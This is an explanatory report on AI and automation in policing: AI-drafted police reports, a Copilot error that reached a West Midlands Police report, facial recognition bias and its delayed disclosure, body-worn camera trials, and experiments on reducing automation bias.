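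Adams et al. tested report quality in 2026 by giving 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. The supervisors were not told which reports were AI-assisted and could not identify them better than chance. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Adams told the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, that the effect was like moving a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

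This is modest evidence of a problem. Only 20 of the reports were AI-assisted, and a difference in accuracy at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real effect. The supervisors rated several qualities, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance. The ratings also measured how accurate a report seemed rather than how many errors it contained when compared with the footage.

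The approval rates may matter more for automation bias. Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved about 22% of each kind, so they were not approving every report they received. A supervisor who has only the report may be able to tell that it lacks detail, but can't know what it left out, such as a man reaching for his waistband.

The ACLU argues that police should not use AI to draft reports at all. It expects many officers to skip the checks because the software is usually right and is meant to spare them tedious work. Vendors can then blame the officer who signed the report. The ACLU compares this with American bomber crashes in the Second World War, in which tired pilots confused two identical levers. Investigators at first blamed the pilots, but the crashes almost stopped once the levers had different shapes.

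The comparison supports designing software around the mistakes people make. It does not by itself support a ban, because the air force kept the bombers and changed the levers. Axon has tried something similar by planting obvious errors in drafts for officers to remove. The ACLU doubts that this works and says many agencies do not use the safeguards.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes a workshop where five groups that included police officers and community representatives assessed the risk of AI transcription and translation of calls, statements and interviews. One group rated the risk low, three rated it medium and one rated it unacceptable.

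### How a Copilot answer reached a police report

An AI error can enter a report that people wrote themselves. West Midlands Police's report to Birmingham's safety advisory group included a match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. According to the Home Affairs Committee, Members of Parliament later heard that the force had been considering the use of AI but had not yet authorised it when someone searched with Copilot.

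Police probably had an early warning that the AI answer might be wrong. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" for earlier matches. If the officer did search those systems and find nothing, police had good reason to check the conflicting AI answer, because a recent European match in London should have left some trace in their records.

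The officer in charge of the tactical plan prepared the report, and Cooke found that it appeared to have approval from the most senior level of the force. But some of its information had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. The force had people whose job was to validate such information, but did not fully use them. Senior approval did little to make up for this, because those who gave it did not know where the information had come from.

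On 6 January 2026, Guildford told MPs, "We do not use AI." PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* reports that he later apologised in writing, explaining that he and an assistant chief constable had believed the match came from Google. A short warning such as "from Copilot, not checked" would have helped, as it would have in the San Francisco number-plate case.

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated the inaccurate information to the advisory group and to Parliament. The Copilot claims about Amsterdam were probably more important than the false match, because the force's assessment of events there was the "tipping point" for its decision to recommend a ban on away fans. The committee does not identify which claims came from Copilot, so their effect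 on that decision is unclear.

The group had already advised against admitting away fans, but Cooke notes that its chair intended to use the written report to consider the issue completely afresh. The false information could therefore have affected whether the group kept that advice.

In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer who helped compile the report allegedly failed to ensure it was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to ensure enough scrutiny. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. It is also investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective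 investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

### Records of the draft and the laws on disclosure

An investigator would at least need to see the software's draft to find out whether an officer checked it. In 2025 EFF reported that Draft One did not keep its drafts. The officer copied the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If the signed report contained a false sentence, nobody could tell from the text alone whether the software or the officer had written it.

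A finished report may not show that the officer used AI. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Fan, 2025) describes a department that had trouble identifying AI-generated reports because officers had mixed the software's text with their own.

Utah was the first American state to require disclosure when police use generative AI to write reports. Under its law, SB 180, a report written wholly or partly with generative AI must carry a notice saying so, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. The notice gives defence lawyers a reason to ask about the software, but the certificate is weak evidence of a careful check, since an officer who only skimmed the draft can also sign it.

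California's SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, goes further. The online magazine The Good Men Project explains that police must label AI-assisted reports and keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the software. The officer must also sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report. The agency must record which footage the software used and keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.

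Comparing the first draft with the signed report would show which statements the officer changed. If the officer changed a statement that a victim refused medical care to one that the victim did not go to hospital, the officer evidently noticed the unsupported detail. If the two versions are identical, the draft may have been accurate or the officer may not have read it. The footage can help determine which, but showing what the officer remembered before reading the draft would require a note or recorded account made beforehand.

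## How police forces adopt and evaluate technology

Axon was well placed to sell report-writing software because many police forces already used its cameras and stored footage on its system. Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, noted Axon's interest in "automated reporting" about five years before the company launched Draft One. One purchase often leads to another in this way, and a force can come to depend on a tool before anyone has measured its effects.

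### From pilot to dependence

Police forces often adopt technology in response to a crisis or a grant. In 1967 an American presidential commission recommended federal funding for police technology, and Vagle writes that companies increased their sales efforts to police departments as spending on the Vietnam War fell. Typically, a vendor offers a cheap or free trial, the force runs a pilot, and officers report that the equipment works. The force then signs a contract and reorganises its work around the tool. A few years later, many of its officers have never done the job without it.

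Body-worn cameras followed this path in the United States. In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed black teenager, and no camera recorded the shooting. That December President Obama proposed spending $75 million over three years to help forces buy 50,000 cameras. In 2015 the Justice Department awarded more than $23 million to 73 agencies. In 2017 Taser renamed itself Axon and offered every American police officer a camera, software and storage free for a year.

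By the end of a free year, a force would have a large collection of recordings on the company's system, some of them needed for trials. It could still switch to another supplier, but it would have to keep access to the old footage, retrain its officers and set up a new way to share video with prosecutors. Other organisations may also come to depend on the cameras. In the northern English force described earlier, officers said that prosecutors had stopped accepting some written statements without video, so officers there could not always go back to using only a notebook, even if the force allowed it.

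A tool can also become routine without each force buying it. According to the Home Office, it added facial recognition to the Police National Database in 2013, when forces were already using the database for other searches. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that forces ran 3,360 face searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. In 2024 they ran more than 250,000. When use grows like this, a chief constable may never have an obvious moment to ask whether the searches work well enough to continue.

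### When forces bought cameras and when the evidence arrived

Forces in England and Wales were the first to try body-worn cameras, in 2005, according to *Police adoption of body-worn video technology in England and Wales* (Roux, 2026). Official guidance on using them followed in 2007, and technical guidance in 2014. All 43 territorial forces now have them. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 32% of local police departments used at least some cameras in 2013. By 2016, 47% of general-purpose law enforcement agencies had acquired them, including 80% of the largest local police departments.

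The table compares these dates with the main experimental evidence.

| Year | Adoption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–07 | First British trials and guidance | No randomised trial |
| 2013 | 32% of US local departments use some cameras | First results from Rialto, California |
| 2014–15 | US federal funding after Ferguson | Rialto results appear in a journal |
| 2016 | 80% of the largest US departments have cameras | Ten trials find no average effect on force |
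| 2017 | Axon offers free cameras | Washington trial finds no detectable effect |
| 2020 | Cameras are routine in many large forces | Systematic review of 30 studies |

The trial in Rialto was small, and one of its researchers, William Farrar, was the city's police chief. Barak Ariel, Farrar and Alex Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned 988 shifts over a year to officers wearing cameras or officers without them. The same 54 officers worked both kinds of shift.

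Officers used force eight times on 489 shifts with cameras and 17 times on 499 shifts without them. The rate was about half as high with cameras, but there were only 25 incidents in total. If cameras had no effect and each incident was independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it, but that total covered shifts with and without cameras. The fall might therefore have had nothing to do with the cameras. For example, officers may have been more careful because they knew their chief was running an experiment. Alternatively, the cameras may have influenced officers even on shifts when they did not wear them, in which case comparing the shifts would underestimate the cameras' effect.

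Ariel and a larger team repeated the experiment in ten trials in several countries and published the results in 2016. On average, cameras had no effect on officers' use of force. The team also counted assaults on officers, which were about 15% more common on shifts with cameras. Officers may have been more willing to report an assault when they had it on video, or may have acted less assertively because they were being recorded. A trial that measured only force and complaints would have missed the increase.

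Results varied widely around the average. In trials where officers followed the rule to record every encounter from the start, they used force 37% less than on shifts without cameras. Where they chose when to record, they used it 71% more. These figures suggest that a strict recording rule might reduce the use of force, but officers were not randomly assigned to follow or ignore the rule, and they may have found it easier to follow on calmer shifts.

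David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock ran a trial in Washington, DC, with a much larger force than Rialto's. They randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear cameras or go without, and found no statistically significant effect on use of force or complaints. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which could have hidden some of the effect. But the trial is strong evidence against a large, general improvement of the kind the Rialto results suggested.

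Some forces had better results. In Las Vegas, Anthony Braga and colleagues randomly assigned 416 officers to work with or without body-worn cameras. The share of officers who used force at least once fell by 37% among those with cameras and by 4% among those without. Officers with cameras also made more arrests and issued more citations. Cynthia Lum and colleagues' 2020 systematic review of 30 studies found no consistent effect on officers' use of force. It found that cameras might reduce complaints, but did not establish whether officers behaved better or people became less willing to complain.

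Buying cameras may still have been the right decision despite these results, because footage can also clear an innocent person or correct a false police report. A chief facing protests after a shooting also could not have waited until 2020 to buy them. But a force can collect evidence while it is buying cameras. Washington could not equip every officer at once, and the researchers used that delay to create a comparison group. Many other forces must have had a similar delay but did not use it this way.

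### How expectations shape the use of a tool

A trial's average effect can hide large differences in how officers use the equipment. In *Realizing the Potential of Technology in Policing*, Koper, Lum and colleagues (2015) studied four American police agencies with more than 1,000 officers each. They collected about 1,700 survey responses and spoke to 339 people in interviews and focus groups. They focused mainly on computer systems and number-plate readers, though two of the agencies also used cameras in patrol cars.

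Koper and colleagues found that officers mostly used new technology for work they already considered real policing. Depending on the agency, between 42% and 74% of patrol officers often used computers to find people of interest, and between 63% and 81% often checked the history of an address or person before answering a call. Only 14% to 49% often used them to choose where to patrol between calls or decide how to deal with a crime problem. They explain this with the idea of a "technological frame", the assumptions people have about what a technology is for.

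Officers were also considerably more likely to use technology for prevention in an agency whose leaders emphasised crime analysis. Supervisors across the agencies tended to use technology to check reports and count officers' activity, and some said that going through the data left them less time to guide their staff. If a force rewards arrests, its officers have little reason to use a crime map for anything else. In most of the agencies, no more than 43% of patrol officers thought that colleagues who used technology creatively were more likely to be rewarded.

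A new records system in one suburban agency had effects that its buyers presumably did not want and that a test of whether it stored reports correctly would not have detected. Officers had to enter more detail than before while learning new offence codes. Two or three years later, 62% of patrol officers said that the agency's computer systems had not made them more productive. Traffic citations fell, and some officers said a stop "wasn't worth it" because of the report they would have to write. Others worried that they were losing track of their surroundings while typing in their cars.

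The same agency had also expanded its use of number-plate readers, which officers liked because they saw the benefit whenever a device identified a stolen car. But the researchers found no clear effect of either change on crime or the share of crimes solved. In a randomised experiment there, officers' use of mobile technology did not appear to make patrols of high-crime locations more effective. In another agency, a system for sharing information about robberies did not increase the number that police solved.

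The study covered a few large agencies that the researchers had not chosen at random. Its fieldwork took place mostly in two of them and is more than ten years old. The study did not measure automation bias, but its findings suggest where to look for it. A candidate list helps detectives do what they already want to do, which is find a suspect, so over-reliance seems a bigger risk with the list than with a map recommending preventive patrols, which officers may simply ignore.

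Roux's thesis examines the same relationship in England and Wales, drawing on interviews with police staff, a camera vendor and a voluntary organisation, and on observations of officers answering emergency calls. Roux argues that researchers have concentrated on people's behaviour and neglected the equipment. A front-facing screen, for example, lets a member of the public see that the camera is recording, and perhaps their own image. Two forces could both report a trial of "body-worn cameras" even if one force's cameras had this screen and the other's had only a small light.

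Roux uses the term "(mis)alignment" for how closely an organisation's practices match a technology's design and purpose. Skipping a witness statement because the camera is running is an example of misalignment, since the camera was supposed to add evidence. Interviews and observation are good ways to discover such practices, but can't show how common they are or whether cameras caused them. The thesis identifies changes in transparency, accountability and the protection of officers. The ten trials measured assaults more directly but revealed much less about why they increased.

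### Why errors stay out of the record

Police forces usually have a record of a tool's successes but often have none of its errors. When a number-plate reader finds a stolen car, the officer makes an arrest, the owner gets the car back and the force can count the recovery. If a face search points a detective to the wrong person, the detective may drop the lead after a few calls, and the case file may show only that police followed it.

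According to CaraComp, inspectors found in 2026 that British police did not always log face searches. If a search isn't logged, nobody can later find out which faces the operator rejected or why the investigator pursued a particular face. Even a complete list of arrests would not show the rejected faces, because no arrest follows when an operator correctly dismisses a bad match. A force could therefore fail to notice that one operator is catching errors that everyone else misses.

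Central systems can count searches automatically, but not outcomes such as the number of innocent people officers questioned as a result. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner obtained Home Office figures showing that in 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database, compared with 5,290 by Greater Manchester Police and 1,727 by South Wales Police.

The people affected often can't help, because they don't know software was involved. Police in London stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, after live cameras wrongly identified him. Wilding and Boffey report that police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, and he took legal action against the Metropolitan Police. When police question someone after a search of stored photographs, they may say only that they are "following a line of enquiry".

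Even when the software matches someone correctly, the match may be to a custody photograph that police should have deleted. Computer Weekly reports a former commissioner's estimate that the national database probably held "several million" such images, and in 2026 inspectors were still finding photographs that forces should have removed. Evaluators who ask only whether the two faces match will count searches that return these photographs as successes.

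Vagle argues that only AI developers have access to data about how people use their products, which helps them improve those products, while the public can do little to audit what developers choose to disclose. Police can add to the problem by reporting only some errors. ShotSpotter's published accuracy rate, for example, depended on customers reporting mistakes.

The people who run pilots usually choose measures that match the reason for buying the tool, such as alerts, arrests or minutes saved, so pilots miss unintended effects. An evaluation of gunshot sensors might count the casings officers found but not how quickly police responded to emergency calls, although the sensors in Chicago appear to have delayed those responses.

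Roux illustrates a related problem, survivorship bias, with a picture of bullet holes on aircraft that returned from combat. Armouring the places with the most holes would be a mistake, because planes hit elsewhere may not have come back. Similarly, the known wrongful arrests mostly involve people with a strong alibi, and wrongful arrests of people without one may go undetected, so a safeguard designed around the known cases could be misdirected.

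### The delayed disclosure of bias in British face searches

An error in police software can stay out of public view even after officials have measured it, as happened with the British face-search software. Wilding and Boffey report that in 2022, a year after an upgrade, Home Office tests found about seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in winter 2023, while working to increase the number of searches significantly.

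Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the new tests had confirmed the bias. They ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that the search had become much less useful because it produced fewer potential suspects. The documents described this as a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

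Their complaint may have been justified, since some of the lost leads were probably correct and dropping them could have left serious crimes unsolved. But when the forces measured usefulness, they counted wrong matches as leads along with correct ones. Before reversing the decision, they could have checked a random sample of the lost matches to see how many had identified the right person. Pete Fussey, who studied London's first live trials, asked whether facial recognition becomes useful only if its users accept bias. The sample would have provided some evidence on that question.

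The test results became public only in December 2025, about 14 months after the reversal. At the rate forces were searching, they probably ran 300,000 or more searches in that time. In 2025, before the results were published, the police inspectorate urged forces to make full use of the technology.

Regular meetings are a weak form of oversight if officials can leave out the most important test result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, but its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says it learned about the bias only about a week before responding publicly. The ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

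The APCC, whose members hold police forces to account locally, said that people had known about the failures "for some time" without telling the affected communities or important policing organisations. It concluded that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards and that policing could not be left to "mark its own homework". The statement is strong evidence that local oversight had failed, because those responsible for that oversight were among the people complaining.

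Another oversight post, that of biometrics commissioner, was vacant for much of this period. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* notes that it had been empty for almost a year when William Webster took it in November 2025. A commissioner might not have received the results either, but the vacancy left one fewer person in a position to ask about them.

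The Home Office gave a more reassuring account, saying that trained staff had always had to check every possible match, that police had reissued their guidance, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm. It also asked the inspectorate to investigate. The inspection was useful, but the human checks were less reassuring, since experiments had already found that people often fail to correct this kind of software. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found continuing bias in the algorithm in November 2026. That month the Home Office announced plans for an independent watchdog to oversee police use of such technologies.

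Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). It did so before the regulator's audit. Pausing is probably easier when a force uses a tool on particular days than when detectives across the country search with it every day.

### Deskilling and produced ignorance

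Effects that develop slowly, such as a loss of skill, may be the hardest to notice. Joh describes deskilling as workers losing the skills they had, and not learning new ones, because machines have taken over so much of the job. In her example, a metalworker who once shaped parts by hand becomes a machine operator as machines take over more of the process, and gradually forgets the craft.

Joh argues that deskilling is "inevitable" in policing. She expects software to write reports and issue traffic tickets, and says it already helps decide who looks suspicious. This last use matters most for her legal argument. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld a stop and search by an officer with decades of experience, partly because he could recognise behaviour that an untrained person might think innocent. If software now directs an officer's suspicion, courts have less reason to defer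 to the officer's experience.

That argument applies even to officers who have lost no skill. A detective with 30 years' experience who stops someone only because of an alert has not used that experience in choosing whom to stop. That the detective will become worse at noticing suspicious behaviour is a separate prediction, which Joh's article supports with examples from other work rather than measurements of police officers.

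Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in their patients or workloads may explain some or all of the drop. A police force could run a similar test by asking officers who have become used to these tools to write a report without software or take a witness statement without a camera.

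Vagle is more concerned with what police never find out, and his essay uses the term agnotology, the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. He argues that the software's workings are hidden from its users, and that a single confident answer discourages them from looking for other evidence. He adds that police can then use the technology as an "accountability sink", something to blame when nobody accepts responsibility.

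The Lipps case fits part of this account. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including relying on another agency's AI tools, and changed their policies, but they did not explain exactly how the earlier policies had led to her arrest. Vagle thinks they probably could not have corrected the facial recognition software even if they had investigated it, because they could not see how it worked.

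The British case suggests that hidden software is only part of the problem. The National Physical Laboratory could measure the algorithm's errors without explaining how it compared faces. Officials already had the results that others didn't know about. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether officials meant to keep people ignorant, as the definition of agnotology requires, or just failed to tell them. A rule requiring prompt publication would help in both cases, while access to the software's code might have made no difference.

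### An evaluation that would find unintended effects

A useful evaluation starts before the force has given the tool to everyone. The force can choose at random which stations receive it first and compare them with stations still waiting. This is usually better than comparing individual officers, because officers who work together can influence each other, as they may have done in Washington. But with only a few stations the results will be less precise, so several forces may need to run the trial together.

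The evaluators also need to look for errors where nobody has complained. The figures in this example are invented. A tool examines 10,000 cases and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check a random sample of 200 flagged cases and find that 20 are wrong, so the tool has probably raised about 100 false flags. They then check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged cases and find three that it should have flagged:

estimated missed cases = 9,000 × (3 ÷ 300) = 90

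A normal pilot report might mention only the 900 or so correct flags. The estimate of missed cases is rough (95% confidence interval about 20 to 260), but even the lower figure is more informative than no estimate. Reviewers should work without seeing the tool's output wherever possible.

An override log would show how officers treated the output. It needs to record the judgement the officer made before seeing the output, the output itself, the final decision and a short reason for any change. This is fairly easy with a risk assessment, because the officer can enter a rating before the program displays its score. With a live facial recognition alert, there is no earlier judgement to record, but the operator can still note why they accepted or rejected the match.

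Police can't reasonably question everyone whose match an operator rejected just to check whether the operator was right. Instead, a second examiner could compare the original images without knowing the first decision, or evaluators could use existing records that show where the person was. Some cases would remain uncertain, and the evaluation should count them separately rather than assume that the operator was correct.

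An evaluation should also record what happened to everyone the tool flagged, including people police never charged. This includes whether officers stopped, questioned, searched or arrested them, how long this took, and whether anyone told them about the software. Evaluators could then compare the harm different ethnic groups experienced as well as the software's error rates for each group. Two groups could have the same false match rate, for example, while officers detained members of one for five minutes and members of the other for an hour.

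To find other side effects, the force should measure things the tool was not meant to change. With cameras, these include assaults on officers, missing witness statements and the time staff spend preparing footage. With automatic alerts, they include how long other callers wait. The force won't foresee every effect, so evaluators should also watch officers at work, as Roux did, and add measures when they notice something unexpected. A repeat test two or three years later, with the tool switched off for some tasks, could reveal a loss of skill that a six-month pilot would miss.

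Before the trial, the force should also decide what results would make it change or stop using the tool, and commit to publishing them. For a face search, it could set the largest acceptable share of wrong leads and the largest acceptable difference between ethnic groups. British police chiefs had no such published limits in 2024, when they had to weigh losing potential suspects against reducing bias. By then, forces were used to the longer lists, and the people most likely to appear on them by mistake did not know the decision was being made.

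## Training and design measures that have been tested

A police force whose officers rely too much on a tool might warn them about automation bias, ask a colleague to check their work, or hold them accountable for mistakes. Researchers tested these remedies in simulated flights in the 1990s, with mixed results. Later experiments varied when people saw the machine's answer or what they had to do before accepting it. Very few of these tests involved police.

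### Training about automation bias

Training is meant to make people notice their tendency to follow the machine, so that they check it more often. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who flew simulated aircraft alone or in pairs with an imperfect aid. Some crews were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, while others were told they had to. A third group also had to check, but first heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

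The aid gave six wrong instructions. Crews who had heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of them, compared with 3.84 for crews who could check the instructions and 3.31 for crews who were required to check them. Training did not significantly affect omission errors.

Published summaries of this research seem to conflict. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote in an abstract that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while according to another abstract it reduced omission errors among students. The figures in Skitka's report support the first version. The confusion may come from a separate experiment in which making students accountable, rather than training them, reduced their omission errors.

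Training may have helped with only one kind of error because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, which can remind a trained person to check it, while nothing appears when the aid misses a problem. Similar training might therefore help a detective reviewing a face match more than an operator whose system has failed to raise an alert.

The benefit is also less certain than the averages suggest, because each group had only about 32 crews. The published figures imply that crews given the explanation made between 0.4 and 2.1 fewer errors on average than crews told they could check (95% confidence interval). Compared with crews told they must check, the interval is from 1.7 fewer errors to 0.2 more. Even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the experiment did not include a retest months later.

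*Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) cites research in which people who saw the automation fail during training became less complacent than people who were only told that it could. A police course could have each officer search for someone who isn't in the database and see how convincing the top candidate looks. This is probably best done before officers start using the tool, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour.

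General courses on AI do not fully prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those whose advice had no added errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

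There appears to be no published trial of automation-bias training in a police force. The low cost of a short course is still a good reason to offer one.

### Adding a second person

Skitka's experiment tested whether a second person would catch errors that the first one missed. Half of the crews were pairs, in which one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone.

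Two-student crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The crews' rate was about three times that, perhaps because each student relied on the other. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone.

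The multiplication problems make the result more relevant to a busy control room than to a reviewer with nothing else to do. Skitka also mentions a related experiment in which two-person crews of professional pilots still showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Half of the student crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but it had no effect. The word appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check.

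A second reviewer can double the staff time for each case. Police already use two people in many face searches, and the EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm some biometric matches. The experiment suggests that a force gains little from the extra time if both people watch the same screen and each assumes the other is paying attention.

### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to justify their decisions may look harder for evidence. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu summarise another experiment in which researchers made some students feel accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. These students checked the aid more often and made fewer omission and commission errors, without taking longer to respond. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu do not mention a similar benefit for students who felt accountable for speed. A force that judges its officers by the time a tool saves may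 therefore be encouraging the wrong kind of accountability.

Accountability did not produce the same result in professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots that the experimenters would monitor their use of the automation and interview them about it afterwards. They told the others that the data computer had broken down, and turned the video camera away. The imposed accountability had no significant effect on performance.

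Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer omission errors. The researchers found this correlation after the experiment, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. It doesn't show that threatening police officers with discipline would produce the same habits.

Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had never appeared, because they expected to see them. An officer who says weeks later that they checked an alibi may be making the same honest mistake, so a supervisor needs a note made at the time of the check.

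Police officers are already accountable in that they sign their reports and may be investigated if something goes badly wrong. In the successful student experiment, however, the students were accountable for their routine performance. A supervisor could come closer to this by reviewing a random sample of decisions, most of which will have caused no trouble, and asking what the officer checked. At ten minutes each, 20 reviews a month would take a little over three hours.

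### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer can compare the two. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared this approach with other ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right advice on three quarters of the questions.

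Some participants saw the AI's advice at once, with an explanation and sometimes a warning that the AI was uncertain. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice. The researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
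|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. People still followed the wrong advice 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw it immediately. Judging from the averages, accuracy also fell slightly on questions where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%, which is why the overall scores were almost equal. These designs would therefore have less benefit, and a greater risk of lowering overall accuracy, with a tool that is rarely wrong.

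Having people make their own judgment first did not work significantly better than making them wait or click a button, so the experiment doesn't show that a police force has to choose it. But it is the only one of the three measures that gives the force the officer's own view to enter in an override log.

Results from online participants need some caution. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had tested specialists on tasks that fitted their own work. People who earn a few dollars for quick answers have little reason to check advice, so a measure that helps them might help a conscientious detective less.

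### Questions and warnings that prompt a check

A program can also display a specific question before it lets someone continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no such questions.

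People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They accepted significantly fewer than people given the "what if" questions, who over-relied the most, but not significantly fewer than people given no questions. Participants still rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. In the meals experiment too, people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Officers' opinions are therefore a poor way to choose between prompts, as they are with explanations.

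For a police report drafted by software, a question about assumptions might be "Which statements here did nobody say aloud?", which would at least direct the officer to a known weakness. Asking for too much may backfire. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu describe an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable. Thinking of two other ways events could have turned out reduced the bias, but thinking of ten increased it, apparently because people took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. A detective might benefit more from giving one serious reason that a suspect could be innocent than from filling in a long form.

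The most promising recent result comes from warnings that vary by case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

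Unlike the word "Verify", the traffic light showed doctors where to look. The trial can't separate the light's effect from the effect of the general accuracy figure, and the advice was wrong far more often than it should be in a working system. Doctors might also come to trust the light without checking, particularly if all four models make the same mistake. Police could run a second company's face recognition software on each match and warn the operator when the two results differ, but both programs could wrongly match a close lookalike.

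### Hiding ranks and comparing blind

Hiding the order in which facial recognition software ranks its candidates prevents detectives from favouring a face because it came first. The best evidence that rank affects judgement comes from fingerprint examination. In 2012 the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues placed 3,680 altered candidate lists among the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, varying the position of the correct print. Examiners missed the correct print more often when it was low on the list. They also made more false identifications near the top, sometimes when the correct print was further down.

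Shuffling the candidate list should reduce examiners' reliance on its ranking and takes almost no extra computing, but an examiner who used to stop at the first few candidates will have to look at them all. The program can hide the scores until the examiner has recorded a decision, then prompt a second look if a rejected face had a very high score. Hiding the scores permanently would waste useful information, since the software is often more accurate than the examiner.

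How a program words its output may also matter. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu describe a study of an aid for pilots whose aircraft were icing up. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger if the aid recommended actions instead of only showing the aircraft's condition. By the same reasoning, "possible resemblance, poor image" is probably safer than "match found".

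The order in which an examiner sees the evidence can also affect what they find in it. After a database search in 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners confirmed the match, knowing a colleague had already made it. Spanish police later matched the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners had begun to see details in the Madrid print because they had seen them in Mayfield's.

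In 2015, Dror and other researchers proposed linear sequential unmasking, a procedure meant to keep a suspect's print from influencing how an examiner interprets a mark from the crime scene. The examiner studies the mark and writes down its features before seeing any suspect's print. The examiner can revise the notes later, but the first version stays on file.

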